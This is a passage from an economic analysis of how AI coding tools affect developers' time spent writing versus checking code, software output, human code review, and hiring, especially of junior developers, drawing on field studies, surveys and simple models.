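coding hours ÷ management hours = p^(1 − σ)

The second ratio is the first multiplied by p, the time each coding action takes. Start with p = 1, so that coding has half the actions and half the hours. Now suppose that AI halves the time per coding action:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding's share of actions | Coding's share of time |
|---|---|---|
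| 0.5 | 59% | 41% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% |

In a 40-hour week at an elasticity of 0.5, the worker's coding actions rise from 20 to 33, but her coding hours fall from 20 to fewer than 17. She spends some of the saved time on management because she wants to keep coding and management roughly in balance, as a maintainer might if every new feature brought more questions from users. At an elasticity of 2, she shifts time from management to coding because coding is now faster, and she codes for nearly 27 hours.

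Hoffmann and colleagues take project management's smaller share of actions as evidence that the elasticity is above one. In their model, however, that share falls at any elasticity above zero. The number of management actions falls only if the elasticity is above one, so a fall in that number would support their view. They report such a fall in an appendix, but it comes from the same comparison at the threshold, so the same caution applies.

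We can also estimate how the developers' use of time changed without knowing the elasticity. According to the main results, coding actions rose by about half relative to management actions. Coding's share of the time spent on the two must therefore have risen, unless the average coding action came to take more than a third less time. Such a large speedup is unlikely from an autocomplete tool that most of the group never used. So if the reported shift is real, these developers probably spent relatively more time coding. The same inference would be unsafe for a tool that makes coding several times faster.

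MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy says the study is about how developers would spend the time they saved. That fairly describes the study's question, but it could easily mislead readers into thinking the researchers measured hours.

### Less writing and more checking

Developers spend much of their week on work other than writing code. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, a 2026 field study, 21 developers estimated that they spent 29% of a normal week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests.

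*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) gives the clearest account of a shift from writing code to checking it. In October 2024 and again in April 2025, the study surveyed professional software engineers who used AI, and 95 people answered both times. The engineers rated how AI changed the time they spent on each of six tasks, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). In the second survey, 82% reported spending less time writing code and 2% reported spending more.

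Vella and Blincoe then grouped designing, writing and restructuring code as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification. Verification had the higher average rating, and the gap grew from 0.26 to 0.53, a statistically significant increase. None of the six individual task ratings changed significantly. Reviewing was the only task with an average above the midpoint, at 3.15. The engineers still reported spending slightly less time on testing than they would without AI.

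The balance can shift this way without anyone doing more checking. In the field study, writing code took 29% of the week, and debugging and testing took 24%. If AI halved the time spent writing code and everything else took as long as before, writing would fall to 17% of the remaining hours, and debugging and testing would rise to 28%.

The engineers may also have done checking that the survey's categories missed. They may not think of reading a suggestion and deciding whether to keep it as "code review", which usually means judging a colleague's finished work. Vella and Blincoe propose a separate category, supervisory engineering work, for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. One participant described the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way". Directing takes time that the simple model of checking left out, because it comes before there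 is any output to check.

Their evidence is about what people believed, and it leaves out anyone who had given up on AI. Developers can badly misjudge how long their work takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when it was allowed.

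The researchers also recorded the developers' screens and labelled the activity on them about every ten seconds. After they removed unreliable recordings, 84 hours of video covering 74 tasks remained. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output, and a somewhat larger share with no activity on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting for the AI took 4%.

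These are true time shares, but they can still be misleading when the total time changes. If a task that would have taken 100 minutes takes 119 with AI, reviewing takes about 11 of those minutes and waiting about 5. Developers would spend fewer minutes writing code only if its share of their time fell by more than 16% in relative terms.

AI may also have sped up writing code more than checking it, because developers used it more for writing. In *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry*, a survey published in January 2026, 70% of respondents used AI at least a few times a week to complete or generate code, while 36% used it several times a week to fix bugs and 25% for testing.

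### When colleagues use AI too

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, a 2025 study of open-source projects, also looked at Copilot on GitHub but found nearly the opposite of what Hoffmann and colleagues found. After the preview came out in 2021, core contributors made about 30% fewer code changes relative to other contributors. (The paper gives 42.9% because its calculation drops a minus sign.) Their reviews covered more projects, and they reviewed about 6% more pull requests, though that increase was only borderline significant.

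The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The comparison at GitHub's threshold measures what happens when one maintainer gets Copilot free and a similar one doesn't. Both maintainers receive any extra code that other people submit, so the comparison can't detect its effect. The study of core contributors includes that effect. If Copilot helps less experienced people write more code, someone has to review it, whether or not the reviewer uses AI.

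The same thing seems to happen in companies. In *The Fast and Spurious*, a survey from October 2025, frequent AI users were more likely to report doing more code reviews, and 84% of respondents said AI hadn't made reviews shorter. One developer was reviewing more "because a couple teammates have adopted AI tools". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, the time they spent reviewing code had grown several times faster than their individual output.

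A study that compares individuals can therefore miss much of the checking that AI creates. An employer who tests a coding tool on a few volunteers could miss it too, because the volunteers' colleagues will do some of it.

### Editor logs and coding agents

Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, studied two years of logs from JetBrains, a company that makes code editors. They compared 400 developers who regularly used the company's AI assistant by 2024 with 400 who never used it. These are the average monthly changes between October 2022 and September 2024:

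| Action in the editor | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | no clear trend | −0.46 |

People with an AI assistant typed more than non-users and made more deletions for each extra character. This is consistent with developers accepting suggestions, then changing them and deleting parts. In a separate survey of 62 developers, 57% said that AI had reduced the time they spent coding, and 15% said it had increased it. Most also thought that AI had either reduced how often they switched between tasks or made no difference.

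The logs don't show that AI caused any of this. Developers with growing workloads may have been more likely to adopt the assistant, and some of the "non-users" probably used ChatGPT or Copilot instead. Keystroke counts are also no better than push counts as a measure of hours. Sergeyuk and colleagues expect the burden of editing and validating to grow as AI writes more code, but their data end before coding agents became common.

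Developers have since started using agents to write much of their code. By the middle of 2026, 90% of professional developers were using agents at work at least weekly, and 68% were using them daily (JetBrains Research, 2026). The same survey asked over 15,000 developers about the code they had produced in the previous month (JetBrains Research, *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). On average, they said that agents had written 47% of it and that they had written 38% themselves with some help from AI and 27% without any. These figures add up to more than 100% because people answered in ranges. Scaled to total 100%, they are about 42%, 34% and 24%.

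About 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, and senior developers were more likely to do so than juniors. Developers in China, Japan and South Korea were about twice as likely as those in Europe to rely on agents this heavily. People who mainly used C or C++ still wrote 38% of their code by hand.

Time spent on coding has become harder to measure. METR began another experiment in August 2025 but reported that the data were unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI (METR, 2026). Some participants also ran several agents at once, so the hours they recorded for each task were no longer very informative. If three agents write code while a developer spends an hour in a meeting, the share of that hour she spends coding is zero.

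### One hour of work, measured four ways

Suppose a developer spends ten minutes describing a change to an agent, ten minutes waiting, 35 minutes reading the result and five minutes correcting it by hand. She then uploads it in one push. Each kind of study would record this hour differently:

| What the researcher measures | What the hour looks like |
|---|---|
| Actions on GitHub | One coding action and no project management, so 100% coding |
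| Screen time | 8% writing code, 58% reviewing AI output |
| Activity in the editor | A little typing and a few deletions |
| Who wrote the code | Almost all of it written by an agent |

All four descriptions are correct. She spent most of the hour checking, but from the GitHub record she would appear to do nothing but code.

The time recorded as checking code also depends on the tool. Early Copilot offered a few lines at a time, which developers read as part of writing. An agent can change a dozen files, and reading those changes is a separate task. Some of the apparent rise in checking may therefore be work that used to go unnoticed during coding. But developers clearly also have more code to read from scratch because they didn't write it themselves.

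Differences in setting may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Maintainers of open-source projects can drop management tasks they dislike and start something new, and surveys suggest that many would rather be coding, whereas employees usually have to review whatever colleagues send. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar results for developers who used a company email address, which is some evidence that the findings extend to employees. But those results cover only public projects, and about 46% of Copilot use took place in weeks when the developer had no public activity.

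### What time shares say about the number of developers

A change in how developers divide their time doesn't show how many of them an employer needs. Imagine that a feature takes 100 hours without AI: 30 for writing code, 20 for checking it and 50 for everything else. With AI, writing falls to 15% of the time and checking rises to 35%. The total could still have gone down, stayed the same or gone up:

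| Hours per feature with AI | Writing | Checking | Other | Jobs if the number of features is fixed | Jobs at a demand elasticity of 0.5 | Jobs at a demand elasticity of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 28 | 40 | −20% | −11% | +12% |
| 100 | 15 | 35 | 50 | none | none | none |
| 120 | 18 | 42 | 60 | +20% | +10% | −9% |

The last two columns use the basic formula for employment, with labour as the only cost. A survey of time shares would give identical results for all three rows. METR's developers were close to the bottom row in 2025, since their tasks took 19% longer, but they believed they were in the top row. An employer who shared that belief might have cut staff and then found that the remaining developers couldn't keep up.

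Even if developers spend more time checking code, their employers may not require careful checks. *The Illusion of Relief* (Dasanayake et al., 2026) surveyed 44 people who work in software. It found that 89% wanted humans to keep control of final decisions and 73% held developers accountable for code that AI had written, but only 52% reported that an expert reviewed individual outputs. Respondents expected to do more guiding, reviewing and validating in the future, but they have an interest in that forecast being true.

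The share of time a task takes limits how much a better tool for it can save. If writing code takes 29% of a developer's week, a tool that made it instantaneous would save at most 29% of her hours, as long as it didn't speed up anything else. Once writing has fallen to 10%, the next improvement in writing can save at most 10%. Employers then have more to gain from reducing the work around the code. In the middle row of the table, better tests that halved the time spent on checking would save 17.5 hours per feature, while eliminating the writing would save only 15.

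## Software work: from faster coding to output and jobs

Computer scientists have a formula for the time a faster tool can save when it speeds up only part of the work. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a calculation that they can share, and the formula now carries his name. If a share f of the work becomes k times faster, Amdahl's law gives:

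new time ÷ old time = (1 − f) + f ÷ k

Say coding is 30% of the work on a new feature. If AI makes coding five times faster, the feature takes 0.70 + 0.06 = 76% of the former time. If coding becomes instant, it still takes 70%:

| Speed of coding | Time per feature | Features per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 85% | +18% |
| Five times as fast | 76% | +32% |
| Ten times as fast | 73% | +37% |
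| Instant | 70% | +43% |

Doubling the speed of coding saves half of the time that faster coding could ever save. Even if a developer is right that AI has made her ten times faster at coding, her employer may get only about a third more features.

Even that may be optimistic, because the formula assumes that the other work takes as long as before. If a feature used to take 100 hours and AI-written code needs six extra hours of review, coding five times as fast brings the total down to 82 hours, not 76. An extra 24 hours of review would cancel the saving entirely. The formula also assumes that people can use the saved time for the remaining tasks. If some people write code and others review it, and the reviewers are already fully busy, faster coding only lengthens the review queue.

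### From lines of code to releases

The economist Mert Demirer, who also worked on the study of AI chains, told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a whole day. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined how much of that speedup carries through to finished software. It combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which tool, for more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026.

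They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete tools such as the early Copilot, "sync" agents that edit files and run code while the developer watches, and "async" agents that work alone on a whole task and then submit a pull request.

Developers who hadn't visibly adopted a tool might have been using AI privately, so they would have made a poor comparison group. The researchers instead matched each new user with a developer from the same week a year earlier who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. These are the combined effects of adopting all three kinds of tool:

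| What the researchers counted | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Each generation of tools increased coding activity far more than releases. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Sync agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. These two tools account for the whole rise in releases, so async agents seem to have added few or none.

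People may adopt a coding agent just as they start a big project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. The researchers found no sign that adopters' activity was already rising faster before they adopted. As a check, they also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Neither test can fully rule out the problem. In earlier field experiments, the effect of autocomplete was about 26%, somewhat below the estimate here.

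### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with effort at the current one. A pull request, for example, takes design decisions and coordination as well as code. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between code and effort at 0.25. Extra code would be useless without extra effort if the elasticity were zero, and enough code could make up for any shortage of effort if it were one or higher.

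If the earlier stage produces A times as much as before and people put in the same effort at the next one, their formula becomes:

new output ÷ old output = [θ ÷ A³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. Trying two values of θ shows how quickly the benefit runs out:

| Output of the earlier stage | Gain at the next stage if θ is 0.5 | Gain at the next stage if θ is 0.9 |
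|---|---|---|
| Doubles | +21% | +68% |
| Rises tenfold | +26% | +115% |
| Becomes unlimited | +26% | +115% |

The gain then shrinks again at every later stage. As in Amdahl's law, the model limits how much final output can rise, however much coding improves. It also implies that a tool that modestly improves software review or release could raise final output more than one that greatly improves coding, because its benefit passes through fewer stages.

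The formula keeps human effort at the later stages fixed, which the researchers admit is a significant simplification. In reality, developers who write code faster can spend some of the saved time on review. Amdahl's law is the other extreme, in which they can move all of it.

Human bottlenecks may not be the only reason the gains shrink from lines to commits to releases, because the size of a commit or release can also change. The table implies that the average commit contains about six times as many lines as before, and the average release about twice as many commits. AI tends to write long-winded code, so counting lines surely overstates the gain in work done. Counting releases could understate the gain, because a release with twice as many changes may also be a better one.

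Data on the use of new software partly address this objection. Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply at Apple and Chrome, mildly at Google and hardly at all at SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't risen at any of the four, and a growing share of new applications attract almost no users.

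The extra applications might be bad, or people might need longer to find good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, so they provide little evidence about demand for a large part of developers' work.

### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company emailed his developers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the product) per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

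The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Very little of this increase came when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more.

By comparing each developer with her own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its former level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and reached everyone at once, so AI may have raised output to anywhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times its former level. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% to 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

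The evidence suggests that developers mostly didn't cheat on this target by splitting one change into two, though it would have been easy. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The cost of the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month between July 2025 and April 2026. That is roughly $19 per pull request, which is cheap compared with a developer's time. But conditions were unusually favourable, since there was no limit on AI spending and a lot of the code was new. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022. Output rose by 12% in older projects, but that could have been due to chance.

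### What happened to review

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests before the surge, this works out roughly as follows:

| What people did | Before | April 2026 |
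|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but only because there were more reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

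This didn't lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These measures are crude and, as He and colleagues acknowledge, can miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. A company that reviews less may also take longer to notice changes it should undo.

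The figures also suggest that the company didn't use its productivity gain to shrink. If total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and pull requests per active developer grew by a factor of 2.09, about 48% more people were submitting code. Some of the additional people were probably managers, whose output rose more than any other group's when they adopted AI, so the company may not have hired that many developers.

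### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies find that AI greatly increases the amount of code people submit, and that human review doesn't keep up. Their estimates for pull requests are fairly close, at 2.5 times for developers on GitHub who adopted every kind of tool and between 1.5 and 2.09 times at the company.

The two studies differ on whether review has to limit output. In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI output is worthless until a person reviews it, unless AI takes over review completely. The company in He and colleagues' study merged many changes that nobody had reviewed, with no visible harm so far. It avoided the bottleneck by accepting less human checking, an option employers always have. An open-source project that depends on a few volunteers to approve changes may find this harder.

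The company's results don't contradict the 30% figure for releases, because He and colleagues counted pull requests, not releases or customers. A company could double its pull requests and still deliver only slightly more of what its customers want.

The studies also differ on whether better models increase the effects of AI tools. Demirer and colleagues find that the effects grow around the time of major model launches. At the company, AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three launches. That test was weak, because only 36 developers were still working without AI by the last launch, and it couldn't detect improvements that reached all developers at once. The larger dataset used by Demirer and colleagues is probably the better guide.

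### METR's trials

In METR's randomised trial from early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, but the tools it tested are now out of date. The trial was small and used mature projects, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The weak results in the company's older code suggest that the setting mattered as much as the tools.

METR described its second experiment in a February 2026 update. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

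Some developers refused to take part in the experiment, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, and that all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true average saving is 35%. If she withholds two-thirds of the tasks with the 60% saving from the experiment, the measured saving will be 22.5%.

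METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier for enthusiastic AI users to decline. It concludes that its figures probably understate the benefit of AI but are very weak evidence of its size. That seems right. The update is a good reason to stop quoting the 19% slowdown as a fact about current tools, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement figure.

### Knowing the problem and knowing how to code

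If AI's mistakes mean that software work still needs people, those people don't have to be developers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

An AI model read each session and rated how much the person seemed to know about the task. Someone can be an expert in this sense without being a programmer, such as an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce. The analysis counted a session as a verified success if the person got what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Comparing similar kinds of work, it found:

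| | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after something went wrong | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after something went wrong, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Most of the benefit came from moving beyond novice level, and deep expertise added only a little more. Working as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than the software group, although they may be more likely to tell the agent when they are satisfied.

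The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts, which could exaggerate the link between them. A person who gives clear instructions looks knowledgeable, and a smooth session makes its user look competent. Anthropic also sells the product and can't observe whether anyone later used the code.

Still, the small gap between occupations is a problem for developers. If an accountant can get a working script from an agent, she no longer has to ask a developer for it. A person still catches the agent's mistakes, but that person works in the finance department. The same does not follow for large systems that many people depend on, because a session-by-session comparison gives little evidence of who can keep such a system running for years.

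### Vacancies, hiring and enrolment

The latest figures on software jobs show different trends, partly because they measure different things. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, reports that US postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Software postings were about 37% below their February 2020 level before the rise and still 27.5% below it afterward, whereas postings overall were back at their February 2020 level.

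Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software job postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a similar rise in listings alongside a 20% fall in employment among young developers.

The recovery may already have stalled. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, reports that open engineering roles at technology companies worldwide grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% in the past year. There were fewer open roles in November than in March. American companies have hired fewer software engineers every year since 2022, when hiring peaked at 239,000. They hired about 113,000 in the twelve months to April 2026.

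Rachitsky notes that openings have risen by 44% since January 2024 while hiring has fallen by 17%, and takes this to mean that good engineers have become harder to hire. That is possible, but companies may also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill, or asking for experience that few applicants have. The two figures also come from different sources, one covering the whole world and the other only the United States.

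Hiring of developers can halve while the number employed stays the same. A developer who moves from one company to another counts as a hire but doesn't change the total, so hiring falls if people change jobs less often because the market feels risky.

Figures for technology workers in general look better. CompTIA (2026), a trade association, reported in October that employers' demand for them was at a three-year high. In December, CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026) described technology employment as on "solid footing", with employers still adding staff. AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported a small loss of jobs across the whole economy, although unemployment fell to 4%. CompTIA counts everyone from network technicians to data analysts, so developer jobs could be declining even though its overall figures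 are good.

The fall in computing enrolment in 2026 mainly reflects students' expectations about jobs, so it is weak evidence that AI is destroying software work. Students may have been put off by predictions about AI, or by older friends who couldn't find work for reasons unrelated to AI. The fall will mean fewer graduates competing for first jobs around 2030, so beginners' chances could improve even if employers create no more junior positions.

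### AI, interest rates and over-hiring

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when people did more online. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates made it more expensive to pay developers now for products that might earn money years later. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that job postings in occupations exposed to AI also began to fall before ChatGPT came out. AI can't have started that decline, though it may have deepened or prolonged it.

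The best attempt to separate these causes concerns junior jobs. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) used a database of nearly all online US job advertisements to compare postings for junior developers, which asked for up to three years of experience, with postings for senior developers, which asked for four or more. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior postings fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones.

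A rise in interest rates wouldn't affect this comparison if it cut junior and senior hiring equally, but companies in trouble often stop hiring juniors first. To account for this, the researchers compared software development with other computing and mathematical occupations that had been through the same slump. The shift away from juniors was 11% to 13% larger in software development. They found no clear shift among mechanical engineers, whose work AI can do less of.

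Employers also began to ask for more experience. The average requirement rose from 5.30 to 5.64 years in twelve months, almost entirely because companies asked for more under the same job titles. AI skills didn't protect beginners. Junior vacancies asking for them fell from 1,915 to 1,029, or 46%, between October 2022 and October 2024. (The paper's figure of 86.1% comes from dividing by the later number.) Senior vacancies asking for AI skills fell by only 9%.

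These comparisons make a general slump a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out over-hiring. Software developers may have had a bigger hiring boom than other computing occupations, and so a bigger correction afterward. The shift away from juniors was strongest at large companies. Westby and colleagues attribute this to those companies' greater ability to adopt AI, but many of them had also over-hired.

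The timing is also suspicious, since the gap opened almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, when it made frequent mistakes and few companies had reorganised around it. Employers may have stopped recruiting beginners because of what they expected AI to do. If so, the tool's actual reliability had little to do with that decision, and its errors couldn't have protected those jobs.

Over-hiring becomes a weaker explanation for the low number of software job postings as the years pass. A company with too many developers in 2022 could have cut back through ordinary departures well before 2026, yet postings are still more than a quarter below their pre-pandemic level. Something more lasting has reduced demand, and AI is an obvious candidate.

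Job postings rose as AI agents became much better in 2025 and 2026, and they rose most in the occupations most exposed to AI. This doesn't fit simple replacement, because if the error-prone AI of 2023 was already replacing developers, the better agents should have replaced more of them. Cheaper software may have increased demand for people who can direct agents, or the market may simply have been recovering from an unusually deep slump. AI probably contributed to the shift from junior to senior hiring, while interest rates and over-hiring probably did more to cause the original fall, but nobody has yet reliably estimated how much each contributed.

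### Whether review and release work has protected jobs

The basic formula for employment gives a rough idea of how much protection the later stages of software work could offer. Treat the increases that Demirer and colleagues found as increases in output per developer, and assume that labour is the only cost:

| Output per developer rises as much as | Jobs if demand is fixed | Jobs at a demand elasticity of 0.5 | Jobs at a demand elasticity of 1.5 |
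|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (2.8 times) | −64% | −40% | +67% |
| Pull requests (2.5 times) | −60% | −37% | +58% |
| Releases (1.3 times) | −23% | −12% | +14% |

If customers want no more software than before, the work between a commit and a release protects about 41 of every 100 jobs. If demand is elastic, the same bottleneck keeps software expensive and so prevents new jobs. Demand for software varies too much for one elasticity to describe it. The app stores offer weak evidence that consumers don't want many more apps, but the company that ordered twice the output had plenty of use for more code.

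The work that follows coding has probably protected many developers so far. The amount of code grew several times over, yet employers kept looking for developers outside the junior end of the market. But only some of this protection comes from AI's errors. Even if the code were always perfect, a company would still have to decide what to build, agree on it with customers and fit it into an existing product.

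Review is the part of software work that depends most on errors, and it has turned out to be the easier part to cut. When AI-written code increased sharply at the company He and colleagues studied, more people reviewed code, but each change got much less review. Developers kept their jobs because the company wanted more software, not because it required someone to read every line.

Release work has been harder to automate, but agents are starting to do some of it. In Anthropic's data, the share of Claude Code sessions spent on operating software, including deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% in seven months. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, AI that helps with release work affects final output much more than AI that only writes code. If agents keep taking on more of this work, releases should start to grow almost as fast as commits, and developers' jobs will depend much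 more on how much new software people want.

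## Which workers errors protect, and which they do not

Software companies kept looking for experienced developers while junior openings fell. If errors protect jobs, they may protect them just as unevenly.

An unreliable tool protects a worker if she keeps a job she would have lost to a reliable tool. This deliberately narrow definition excludes the bank tellers, whose jobs didn't depend on the cash machines' errors. A protected worker may still earn less, work fewer hours or spend her days on duties she dislikes. The definition also covers only people who already have jobs. If a firm stops recruiting, errors could protect all its employees while graduates can't enter the occupation.

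### Why checking favours experience

Suppose a consultancy writes 40 reports a week. Each takes a beginner six hours to draft. An experienced colleague spends three hours on planning and the client, and one hour reading the draft. A tool then takes over the drafting, but its mistakes are harder to spot than a beginner's, so reading a draft takes two hours. With 40-hour weeks and no extra demand for reports, the firm needs:

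| Staff | Before the tool | Tool that never errs | Tool whose drafts need checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Experienced | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The errors save one experienced worker's job and create a vacancy for another. They do nothing for the six beginners.

The firm could ask beginners to check the drafts, since they cost less. Say an uncaught error costs $1,000, and a half-hour check costs $40 in an experienced worker's time or $20 in a beginner's. The experienced worker catches 90% of errors. The average gain from each check, after paying for it, is:

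| Share of drafts with an error | Experienced checker | Beginner who catches 40% | Beginner who catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $20 | $40 |
| 5% | $5 | $0 | $10 |
| 3% | −$13 | −$8 | −$2 |

If beginners catch only 40% of errors, the firm prefers an experienced checker whenever checking is worth paying for. If beginners catch 60%, the firm prefers them when between about 3.3% and 6.7% of drafts contain an error, and below that range it stops checking. Beginners are therefore most likely to become checkers where mistakes are easy to see, as in dictated medical notes. These jobs probably won't pay well, as Autor and Thompson's work on expertise would suggest.

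Experience seems to help when a tool goes wrong, as it did in Anthropic's coding sessions. But false AI suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists, so an employer can easily overestimate how much seniority helps.

### What German managers say they would do

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) tested whether the kind of work affects managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. They added questions to a business survey of the heads of German firms, and 1,435 firms in manufacturing and the information economy took part between June and August 2026.

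Every manager imagined that the firm had a lasting need for more capacity in work that beginners typically do. For 730 randomly chosen firms, the work was standardised, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer questions. For the other 705, it required judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations. Managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

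The average rating for standardised work was 3.2. Complex work lowered the rating by 0.54 points, after adjusting for differences between the firms and managers. Complex work also raised the importance managers gave to human review of AI output, but only by 0.15 points, partly because they already rated its importance at 4.3 out of 5 for standardised work.

Managers thought it very important that a person check the AI's standardised work, yet many were willing to use AI for that work instead of hiring a beginner. This counts against the idea that human review will save beginners' jobs. Presumably the managers expected existing staff to do the checking. The difficulty of the work protects beginners in this experiment, and errors are only one possible reason for that. Rost and Stephany didn't ask managers whether they feared mistakes or thought AI couldn't do the job.

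Before they read the scenario, managers had also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years:

| Expected effect on hiring | Beginners | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany predicted that firms would expect to increase hiring of experienced people, who could supervise the AI. Managers, however, expected AI to reduce hiring of both experienced and less experienced staff, with a smaller reduction for the experienced. In the consultancy example, the firm needs an extra experienced worker because checking takes longer, but the managers in Rost and Stephany's study seem to expect AI to save more labour than the checking adds.

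These ratings measure intentions. About one firm in eight replied, and nobody faced consequences for a wrong decision. The ratings also can't be converted into a number of jobs, and a few firms that hire many people could outweigh a larger number that hire slightly fewer. The option "We already do this" comes closer to measuring actual behaviour, and 7.6% of managers ticked it for standardised work, compared with 4.8% for complex work. This difference is in the same direction as the ratings, but few firms had yet made the choice that the experiment asked about.

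Falling revenue may also affect the forecasts. Among firms whose revenue was falling and that expected it to fall further, 41.9% thought AI would reduce their hiring of beginners, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. Struggling firms may have more reason to replace people with AI, or their managers may be attributing to AI cuts they would have made anyway.

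### Young workers in exposed occupations

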